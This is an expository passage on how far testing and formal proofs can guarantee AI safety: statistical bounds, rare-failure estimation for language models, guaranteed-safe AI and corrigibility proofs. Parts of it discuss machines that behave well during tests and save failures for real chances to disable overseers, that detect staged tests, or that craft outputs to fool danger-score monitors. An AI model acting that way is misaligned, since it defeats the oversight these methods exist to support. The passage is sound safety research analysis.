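Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In one experiment, it chooses between two options that each pay 1 or nothing. The first pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step, perhaps because an opponent is choosing them. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent takes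 the second option and can count on an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent must also guess where in each range the probability lies. If it treats all values in each range as equally likely, it expects averages of 0.5 and 0.6 and also takes the second option. If it believes the probabilities are close to 0.7 and 0.4, it takes the first option and may average only 0.3.

In another of their experiments, one option gives a reward more often than the other, but in risky worlds it occasionally causes a catastrophe, a loss of 1,000 points. When 99% of the worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that had started out thinking only 1% were risky suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs. The infra-Bayesian agent, which didn't assign a probability to being in a risky world, did so in 4%, the same as a Bayesian that had started with the correct figure. When 99% of the worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian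 agent's caution left it a median of 39.6 points short of the best possible policy, compared with 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian. In both cases, Aryal and colleagues had included the risky worlds among the agent's hypotheses, so the danger wasn't an unknown unknown.

The theoretical results concern agents that have to learn which of many partial hypotheses is true. An agent's regret is the gap between the reward it earns and the reward that the best action would guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy proved limits on regret for a broad range of such problems, but their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time learner for a special case, in which the rewards are linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations about the average outcome. The learner keeps its total regret over T rounds to roughly √T, so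 quadrupling the number of rounds halves the average regret. They also showed that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so there may be little room to extend the result.

These results still require a true hypothesis on the list, though it can be partial. They also give little protection against traps, because every round offers the same choices under the same hypothesis. To allow for a poisoned reservoir, a hypothesis would have to permit bad outcomes after every later action, so it could guarantee only a very low reward.

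Infra-Bayesianism therefore handles unknown odds directly, and it handles a missing hypothesis when a vaguer hypothesis on the list is true. It can sometimes handle a missing concept too. The engineer of 1800 could have boiled the water without knowing about microbes, because he could recognise illness and knew it was bad. But the agent needs a reward for every outcome it might observe. The ants could have counted their dead without understanding the fungus, but they had no way to assign a reward to a journey at close to the speed of light.

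## Statistical guarantees from testing

A developer who can't list the ways a machine might fail can still put an upper bound on how often it fails, by running it many times and counting the failures. The standard guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − δ, the machine's chance of failing on any one use is at most ε, provided that its uses come from the same source as its tests. The developer chooses δ, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence.

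### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails on each use with probability p, independently of its other uses. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% limit, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A machine with a failure rate above 3/n has less than a 5% chance of passing all of n independent tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

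| Tests passed without a failure | 95% limit on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The 3 in the formula is ln(1/δ), where δ is one minus the confidence level, so a developer who wants 99.9% confidence needs only 2.3 times as many tests. Ruling out rarer failures takes many more, because each tenfold reduction in the limit requires ten times as many tests. But the number of tests doesn't depend on the size of the machine or on how many inputs it can receive, so the method works for language models that nobody could check exhaustively.

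The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If twenty developers each run n tests on a machine whose failure rate is 3/n, about one will see no failures by luck.

A person or program has to recognise each failure. If the judge overlooks half of all failures at random, the limit doubles to 6/n. If it always overlooks one kind of failure, the tests put no limit on how often that kind occurs. The tests must also be independent. Ten thousand rewordings of the same hundred questions may provide little more evidence than a hundred tests.

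### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced the problem of testing for rare failures long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

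They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, measure how the failure rate falls and extrapolate. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program. If two versions each failed independently on one input in 100,000, both would fail on only one in 10 billion. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can confirm independence at such low rates without the same impractical amount of testing. The same objection applies to a developer who multiplies the error rates of an AI's separate safeguards.

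Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They found that combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, helps but is not enough to validate ultra-high dependability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

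AI developers have one advantage, because copies of a model are cheap. A service with a billion uses a day handles three billion short conversations in three days, so a rich developer could run that many as tests if it had a good enough automatic judge. But if an agent works for a day on each task, a million copies would need more than eight years to complete three billion tests.

### Starting from other evidence

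The rule of three doesn't account for what people knew before the tests. A Bayesian assessor uses that knowledge by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate (a prior) and updating it on the results. People can rarely justify a complete prior, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial one. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, considers every prior that fits, and reports the most cautious result.

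For example, suppose that evidence about a program's design justifies 90% confidence that it never fails, and the assessor wants 95% confidence that it fails at most once in a million uses. The most cautious prior puts the remaining 10% on a rate just above one in a million, because that is the unacceptable rate most likely to survive the tests. If θ is the initial confidence that the program never fails and b is the target rate, then the confidence after n clean tests is

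θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n).

With θ = 0.9, this reaches 95% after about 750,000 tests, compared with 3 million under the rule of three. With θ = 0.5, it takes 2.9 million, so weak evidence barely reduces the number of tests needed.

The evidence must also support a failure rate better than the target. Suppose the target is one in a million, and the assessor begins with 90% confidence only that the rate is *at most* that. The most cautious prior then puts 90% probability on a rate of exactly one in a million and 10% on a rate just above it. Passing every test is about equally likely at either rate, so confidence stays at 90% however many tests the system passes.

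Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate a related figure, the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future. If an assessor considers all failure rates from 0 to 1 equally likely and then sees n tests without a failure, the probability that the next n uses will also be free of failures is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about half. If the assessor instead starts out 90% confident that the program never fails, that probability is at least 97%, however the remaining 10% is spread over other failure rates.

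That's a big improvement, but it is hard to see what could justify 90% confidence that a language model never fails. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained for safety. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

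### PAC and conformal bounds

A developer who tests many versions of a machine and releases one with a clean record has given luck more chances. If there are K versions, the probability that any version with a failure rate above ε passes all n tests is at most K(1 − ε)^n. Solving for ε at 95% confidence gives a limit of about

(ln K + 3)/n.

With 10,000 tests and 1,000 versions, the limit is about one in 1,000, roughly three times the limit for a single version. This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound. It is calculated from the test results and a list of versions fixed before testing, and it holds for whichever version the developer picks from those that passed every test.

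Training also selects one network from many candidates. A network with 27 billion 16-bit weights has about 2^(4 × 10^11) possible settings, so ln K is about 300 billion. The bound therefore gives no guarantee based on a network's behaviour on its own training examples unless there are more than 300 billion of them. More refined bounds can do better, but it is easiest to run fresh tests on the finished network, because then K is 1.

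Conformal prediction can set the threshold for an alarm. Suppose a monitor gives every output a danger score, and a developer has collected 99 harmful outputs. She sets the alarm to sound for any score at or above the fifth-lowest of the 99. If the next harmful output comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of ranking among the lowest five and not setting off the alarm.

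This guarantee holds for any monitor, even a useless one, though a useless one would also stop about 95% of harmless outputs. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a million requires 999,999 examples of harmful outputs to set the threshold. The 5% miss rate is also an average over all harmful outputs, so the misses could include all of the worst ones.

Both methods assume that future cases resemble past ones. If no situation is more than ten times as common in use as it was in the tests, the failure rate is at most ten times as high. But if a situation comes up in use that could never have come up in the tests, there is no such limit. An attacker who learns to write harmful outputs with low danger scores also breaks the conformal guarantee, because those outputs no longer come from the same source as the 99.

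### One action, chosen on purpose

Suppose a machine behaves well except when it gets a real chance to disable its overseers, which happens in one use in ten million. It has a 99.9% chance of passing all of 10,000 ordinary tests. The developer then truthfully announces that it fails at most three times in 10,000 uses, and its actual failure rate is 3,000 times lower. But at a billion uses a day, it gets about a hundred chances a day to disable its overseers.

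The failure rate is misleading here because it gives every use the same weight. Most uses of a machine are unimportant, so random faults mostly happen when little is at stake. But a machine that chooses when to fail can save its failures for the uses where they would do the most damage.

Copies of a model can also fail at the same time. They all have the same weights, so a date or a news story that causes one copy to fail may cause the rest to fail too. If every copy fails on the same day once in ten years, the average failure rate is about 0.03%, the same as for a machine that fails at random on three uses in 10,000. The two are not equally safe, and a week of testing would probably miss the simultaneous failure.

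Testers can respond by staging the opportunities that worry them. If a machine passes 3,000 independent tests in which it appears to have a real chance to disable its overseers, the rule of three limits its failure rate to one in 1,000 chances. This bound is much more relevant, but a machine that gets a hundred chances a day could still fail once every ten days on average. The bound also gives no assurance if the machine can tell staged chances from real ones, and current models often suspect that they are being tested.

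### Estimating failures too rare to see

Several groups have tried to measure failures that ordinary testing would miss. A model can answer the same query in different ways, so a query that it refused in every test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing something dangerous. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a sample of queries tends to grow predictably with the size of the sample.

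If the highest probability among the queries is 10^(−k), each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies k by roughly the same factor. For instance, if the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10^(−8) and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^(−4), k has halved, so the forecast for 10,000 queries is 10^(−2). In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the sample.

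The researchers tested this on Claude models with 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because this takes less computing than measuring the probability of any harmful answer.

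The method assumes that queries in real use come from the same source as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt to the model. It also assumes that the risk rises smoothly. If a model misbehaves only in response to one specific trigger, its ten riskiest test queries may not reveal this.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has tried to estimate such probabilities more directly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied three small transformers. For each model, they picked words that it outputs for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and measured the true rates by running the model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then tried estimation methods that were allowed only about 65,000 runs, too few for most of these words to appear even once.

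One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered source that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the alteration. If the altered source makes an input 1,000 times as likely, each failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. The other approach records the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and recombines the parts in every possible way. This turns 65,000 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method doesn't need to find an input that causes the failure, but it assumes that the two parts vary independently.

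On the largest of the three models, the better importance-sampling method was typically wrong by a factor of about 5 and the recombination method by about 9. Giving the same best guess for every word would have been wrong by a factor of about 14. Even these figures make the methods look better than they are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates using some of the true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would know those rates in practice.

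Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that don't search for a failure, because the search can be hopeless. Nobody can find an input that makes the cryptographic function SHA-256 produce a particular output, but anyone can treat the output as random and estimate how often a random input would produce it. They suggest using such estimates on machines that behave well only during tests. A tester would construct a source of inputs so broad that every situation the machine could meet has at least a tiny probability, and estimate the probability that an input from this source leads to a catastrophic action.

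The probability could be extremely small, though. If the machine waits for a 128-bit password, a random guess succeeds about three times in 10^39. Experiments so far have confirmed their estimates only down to about one in 10^9. The definition of a catastrophic action must also be strict enough that the machine could never meet it by accident, since even a very rare accident would mask the probability being estimated.

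### The estimates of 2026

Several papers in 2026 improved on these results. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling with an unsafe version of the model, made by adding a pattern to its internal activity that weakens refusals. With 500 samples, they could estimate harmful-answer rates of around one in 10,000, and in general they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer, so an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the next. For one abusive request to the model Phi-4, a paraphrase raised the estimated probability from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

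In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) created the unsafe version by changing the model's weights. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, it was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the unsafe version. On the small model GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

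The weakness is that an unsafe version may find one route to a failure and miss another. Its samples will then be consistent and the estimate will look precise, but it will be too low. Yang and colleagues accept that the observed samples can't certify that no route was missed. This matters most for a machine that hides a failure, because the unsafe version would have to find the hidden route.

Parulekar and Liu split one very rare event into a chain of likelier ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. Their method searches through the network's internal activity, keeps the cases closest to the failure, and continues the search from those. It was often the most accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates equally. When they penalised underestimates more heavily, Wu and Hilton's recombination method did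 best because it tends to overestimate. The methods that search for failing inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which is the most dangerous mistake in a safety assessment.

ARC's follow-up, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), starts from a mathematical description of the inputs, such as their averages and correlations, and calculates how each layer of the network transforms it, without using samples. With about as much computing as 5,700 ordinary runs of the network, this method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%, but only for networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues expect that making such estimates for trained networks, and for networks designed to deceive, will require information about how the weights were produced.

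### What a developer could honestly promise

Suppose a developer runs three million independent tests and finds no failure. It could state with 95% confidence that, for requests like those received last month, this version of the machine with its present safeguards produces an output the judge would count as harmful in at most one use in a million. The guarantee depends on each of these conditions, so it no longer applies if, for example, the developer retrains the machine or removes a safeguard.

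To use this statement, other people would need to know how the developer drew the tests, how many versions it tried first, and how often the judge misses harmful outputs, including ones written to fool it. They would also need evidence that the machine behaves the same way whether or not it detects signs of a test, and continued monitoring to show whether real requests still resemble the tested ones. The developer could add estimates of rarer failures if it labels them as estimates and reports how far off they typically are and which routes to failure it searched.

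None of this limits the harm from a single failure. Whether one in a million is acceptable depends on that harm and on standards that a later section discusses. If one failure could be catastrophic, the developer needs a separate argument that the machine can't cause the catastrophe, for instance because it has no access to the necessary equipment, or that it wouldn't even if it had a real chance.

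## Proofs of safety relative to a model of the world

Testing can only limit how often a machine fails. Ruling out a particular catastrophe requires a proof, based on a model of the world, that the machine's actions never lead to it.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building advanced AI around proofs of this kind. Besides the AI, a "guaranteed safe" system has a world model that describes how the AI's outputs lead to outcomes, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

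The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check each action it proposes. Unlike the checks on networks described earlier, which could only relate inputs to outputs, this approach uses a world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from trained simulators that nobody can inspect, through causal models audited by experts, to models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people want. Verifiers range from informal tests to a proof short enough for a person to read.

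### A tank that never overflows

Suppose a controller fills a 1,000-litre water tank. The world model has three assumptions:

- the supply valve adds at most 50 litres a minute when open and nothing when closed;
- no water enters the tank in any other way, though people may draw off any amount at any time;
- the gauge is never wrong by more than 10 litres.

The specification is that the tank never holds more than 1,000 litres. The controller reads the gauge once a minute. It opens the valve for the next minute if the gauge shows 900 litres or less, and otherwise closes it.

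The proof assumes that the tank holds at most 1,000 litres at the start of some minute. If the gauge shows more than 900, the valve closes and the level can't rise. If it shows 900 or less, the tank actually holds at most 910 litres and can gain at most 50, so it reaches at most 960. Either way, the tank still holds at most 1,000 litres at the start of the next minute, and the same reasoning applies to every minute after that. The proof therefore covers unlimited time and every possible pattern of use, which no number of tests could do.

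The tank can still overflow. The gauge might jam at 300, or the valve might stick open. The water company might raise the pressure enough for the valve to deliver 200 litres a minute, which could take the tank from 910 litres to 1,110. The proof remains valid in all these cases because it applies only to tanks that fit the world model.

The specification can be wrong too. A controller that never opens the valve satisfies it but leaves people without water. A controller that drains the tank into a neighbour's cellar also satisfies it. The owner could add that the tank must never hold less than 100 litres, but no controller could guarantee that, because the world model lets people draw off any amount.

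A faulty verifier may also accept an invalid proof or a proof about the wrong program. For example, it might treat gauge readings as numbers of any size when the controller's chip can't store a number above 255. Someone might also install an older version of the program than the one the verifier checked.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the specification holds for n steps with a probability of at least

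(1 − ε)^n.

For the tank, a step is a minute. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety for a year is only 59%, and if ε is one in a billion, it is 99.95%. But the rule of three implies that establishing an ε of one in a billion by observation alone would take 3 billion minutes without a fault, or about a year of watching 5,700 tanks. The proof makes it unnecessary to test the program's logic, but people still need statistical evidence about the valve.

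### Is proof the only route?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the stronger claim that proof is the only way to build advanced AI that people can control. They want AI to discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets a specification. Hardware would then run only code that has such a proof. They expect that the powerful systems people deploy would generally not be neural networks, whose workings they consider too messy to verify easily.

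Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists who use AI to design and release a virus. The design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any stage. These proofs might be very hard to find, but they are easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker only 300 lines long, and even a superintelligent machine can't make it accept a false theorem.

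Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only proofs of safety will work, starting from Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorem). The theorem implies that any statement true in every situation that satisfies some axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A powerful AI might find that way and would use it if it were malicious.

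This is right about the situations the axioms allow, but some of those may never happen. If the tank's world model left out the limit of 50 litres a minute, nobody could prove that the tank never overflows, yet the real valve might never deliver more than 50. The theorem is also about whether a proof exists, not whether anyone has found one. For a finite machine, the only proof may be a list of cases too long to write out.

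If a guarantee means mathematical certainty, only proof can provide one. But Tegmark and Omohundro also conclude that their approach is probably the only way to avoid existential risk. That doesn't follow, because a system can be safe without anyone having proved it.

They add that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what is provably impossible". That holds only as far as the world model is accurate. On some memory chips, a program that repeatedly reads one row of memory can change the data in the next row, which would be impossible if memory worked as programmers usually model it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. The proposed remedy is to extend the proofs to the hardware and add sensors that detect tampering. This would block known attacks, but the new proofs would depend on a model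 of the hardware and sensors.

### Physical detail, missing data and harm

Sceptics doubt that anyone could write a world model accurate enough for the dangers that matter most. Suppose someone wants to prove that a new strand of DNA is harmless to people. A leading cell simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, with about 2 billion atoms. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its damage. *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares asking for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

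A perfect model of physics would also need data about the starting conditions. Researchers at Google mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 million gigabytes and still contained errors. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a molecule's toxicity can't be determined from physics alone, since it depends on facts about human cells. They would infer those facts from data and allow conservatively for uncertainty.

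Harm is hard to specify even when the facts are known. A genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context, so a rule against misinformation would have to account for what the audience believes. Dalrymple and colleagues say that proving a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model. Proving that it never gives advice it *believes* to be harmful would instead require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Replacing harm with something easier to measure is also risky, because a machine that optimises hard for the measure may find cases where it scores well and people suffer.

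Defenders reply, as they do about the halting problem, that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify. Defenders add that engineers can also choose specifications that avoid the difficult science. For instance, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. This needs a list of forbidden sequences and a proof about the machine, but no model of the human body. The reply works for known pathogens. To block unknown ones, the synthesiser might have to make only sequences already known to be harmless, which would prevent it from making most new medicines.

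Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow. An AI could plan one attack with a model that is far too narrow to prove that no attack will succeed, just as a burglar can get in through one unlocked window without knowing about the others. The AI's model might also be encoded in its weights in a form that nobody can audit.

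The best reply from proponents of these proofs is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit, so people can look for the weak ones. But a proof can still leave out a lot. When engineers formally verified a computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, they showed that its design would compute as intended, but they did not try to prove that the rover would land safely.

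### What ARIA has changed

In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to put the proposal into practice through Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple originally led. ARIA aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

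Both aims have changed. ARIA (2025) stopped a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because it expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million went instead to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

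ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. A good precedent for this narrower goal is seL4, the formally verified core of an operating system. Ammann reports that it withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people.

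Secure software would make it harder for an AI to escape or steal something, but it wouldn't give the AI the right purpose. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. It also argues that a developer who built only verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

### The worst plausible theory

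A verifier can use several world models instead of one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a list of theories about the world and put an upper bound on the probability of harm, using the still-plausible theory under which harm is most likely.

Their learner gives each theory a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. Let p be its current probability for the true theory. For a possible observation z, let T(z) be the probability of z under the true theory, and M(z) the average probability of z under all the theories, weighted by how much the learner believes each one. If the learner observes z, p becomes p × T(z)/M(z), so 1/p becomes (1/p) × M(z)/T(z). Since z really occurs with probability T(z), the average new value of 1/p is

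Σ T(z) × (1/p) × M(z)/T(z) = (1/p) × Σ M(z) ≤ 1/p.

The sums cover the observations that the true theory allows, so the M(z) add up to at most 1.

This means 1/p never rises on average. A positive quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. For the same reason, a gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever holding £20. So if the learner initially gives the true theory probability w, p never falls below δw, with probability at least 1 − δ.

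The learner now ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and all those above it. This total can't exceed 1, so if α is less than δw, the true theory is always among those kept. Therefore, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

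For example, suppose w is 1% and δ is 5%, so α must be just under 0.0005. The learner has three theories left, with probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, under which the risk of an action is 0.1%, 1% and 80% respectively. The average risk is 0.27%, but the learner keeps all three theories, so the bound is 80%. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action.

The bound requires the true theory to be on the list with a positive initial probability, which is the realizability assumption again. The developer also has to choose α without knowing w. If the theories are programs and each extra bit halves a program's initial probability, a true theory 100 bits long starts at about 10^(−30). The learner then has to keep very implausible theories. Some of these may resemble the fearful models of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which no earlier data can rule out.

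Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a small game. On each of up to 25 turns, an agent picks one of ten actions. Higher rewards are better, but a reward above some threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. The average reward for each action depends on a hidden string of ten binary digits. All 1,024 possible strings are equally likely at the start. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005.

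Across 10,000 games per setting, guardrails with a very small α prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, they rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, the cautious guardrail performed much like one that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

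In larger problems, calculating the probability of every theory would take far too long. In his wider proposal for a cautious "Scientist AI", Bengio would train a neural network to estimate these probabilities. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for the network's mistakes, and how to keep an agent from learning to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### Five objectives in order

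Some researchers replace harm with a simpler specification. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses corrigibility, which means that a machine lets people correct it or shut it down. In his basic model, an assistant can act at once, wait for a human to approve the action or shut it down, or switch itself off. It scores its choices on five objectives, from highest to lowest priority:

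1. deference, which scores 1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off;
2. switch access, with a penalty for affecting whether the off switch works;
3. truthfulness, which scores 1 if all its statements are true and −1 otherwise;
4. low impact, with a penalty for changing how achievable a range of other goals would be;
5. the task, which scores between −B and B.

The assistant multiplies these scores by weights α₁ to α₅ and adds them up. The weights must be far enough apart that success at the task can't compensate for disobedience. Waiting instead of acting gains 2α₁ on deference. Acting could gain at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ on truthfulness, impact and the task together, so Nayebi requires 2α₁ to be larger. He calls the difference Δ₁, and defines similar safety margins Δ₂ and Δ₃ for truthfulness and low impact.

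Nayebi proves that an assistant with the best possible strategy always waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth and avoids irreversible side effects. Within those limits, it does the task as well as it can. This follows fairly directly from the way he chose the scores. It is more informative to ask what happens if the assistant learns the scores imperfectly. If its learned total is wrong by at most ε_model, and its strategy falls short of the best by at most ε_ctrl, its probability of failing in a single round is at most

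(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

If every margin is at least 0.5 and both errors are 0.001, this is at most 3%.

Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to copies that the assistant makes of itself, but the conditions become very restrictive. Let γ be the value of a reward one round from now as a fraction of its value today. He requires every margin to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The margin Δ₃ is less than α₄, and S is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are all larger than α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. With γ that low, the factor that multiplies the errors exceeds 400 million after ten rounds. The theorem is therefore useful only for an assistant that barely plans ahead and, unless its errors are minuscule, works for only a few rounds.

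Even in a single round, much of the alignment problem is hidden in ε_ctrl. A network that had learned a different goal could have a very large ε_ctrl, and tests of its behaviour might not reveal this. Nayebi also proves that an assistant can be corrigible without being beneficial, or the reverse. He can guarantee that his assistant does no harm on average in a single round, but only if the human shuts it down whenever that looks better and the shutdown itself is harmless.

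Nayebi describes his framework as the first implementable one with guarantees of this kind. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman had already designed a safety layer for score-maximising agents and proved that it makes them corrigible in a large set of "non-hostile universes". He warned that hostile universes may contain forces strong enough to break the safety layer.

Attackers might also overwrite the five objectives. Nayebi uses the halting problem to prove that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. He says the problem becomes tractable over a limited number of steps, because a fast randomised check can decide whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero.

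That claim seems too strong. An agent could randomly assign true or false to each variable in a 3-SAT problem and misbehave only if the assignment meets every condition. Its probability of misbehaving is zero exactly when the problem has no solution, so Nayebi's check could also be used to solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible. Running the agent many times can show that violations are rare but can't rule them out.

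### Short proofs about trained networks

To apply a theorem like Nayebi's to a trained network, someone would have to prove that the network behaves as the theorem assumes. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to make such proofs shorter by first working out how a network computes its output. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

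The networks turned out to give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copy whichever number gets the most attention. Knowing this simple method makes it possible to check fewer cases than all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible sequences. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network is right about certain simpler sequences, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right about the more complicated sequences related to them.

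| Method of proof | Computing operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also simplify the network's internal calculations | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because Gross and colleagues had to assume the worst about everything their explanation left out. The networks contain small irregularities that look like noise and hardly affect the answers, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that their effects all add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a network separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

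This is a serious obstacle for large models, where errors can build up over many more layers. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the noise doesn't build up. They suggest estimating the noise's typical effect instead of proving a limit on its worst effect. ARC, which funded the work, has since developed such estimates for random networks (see the previous section), but they aren't proofs.

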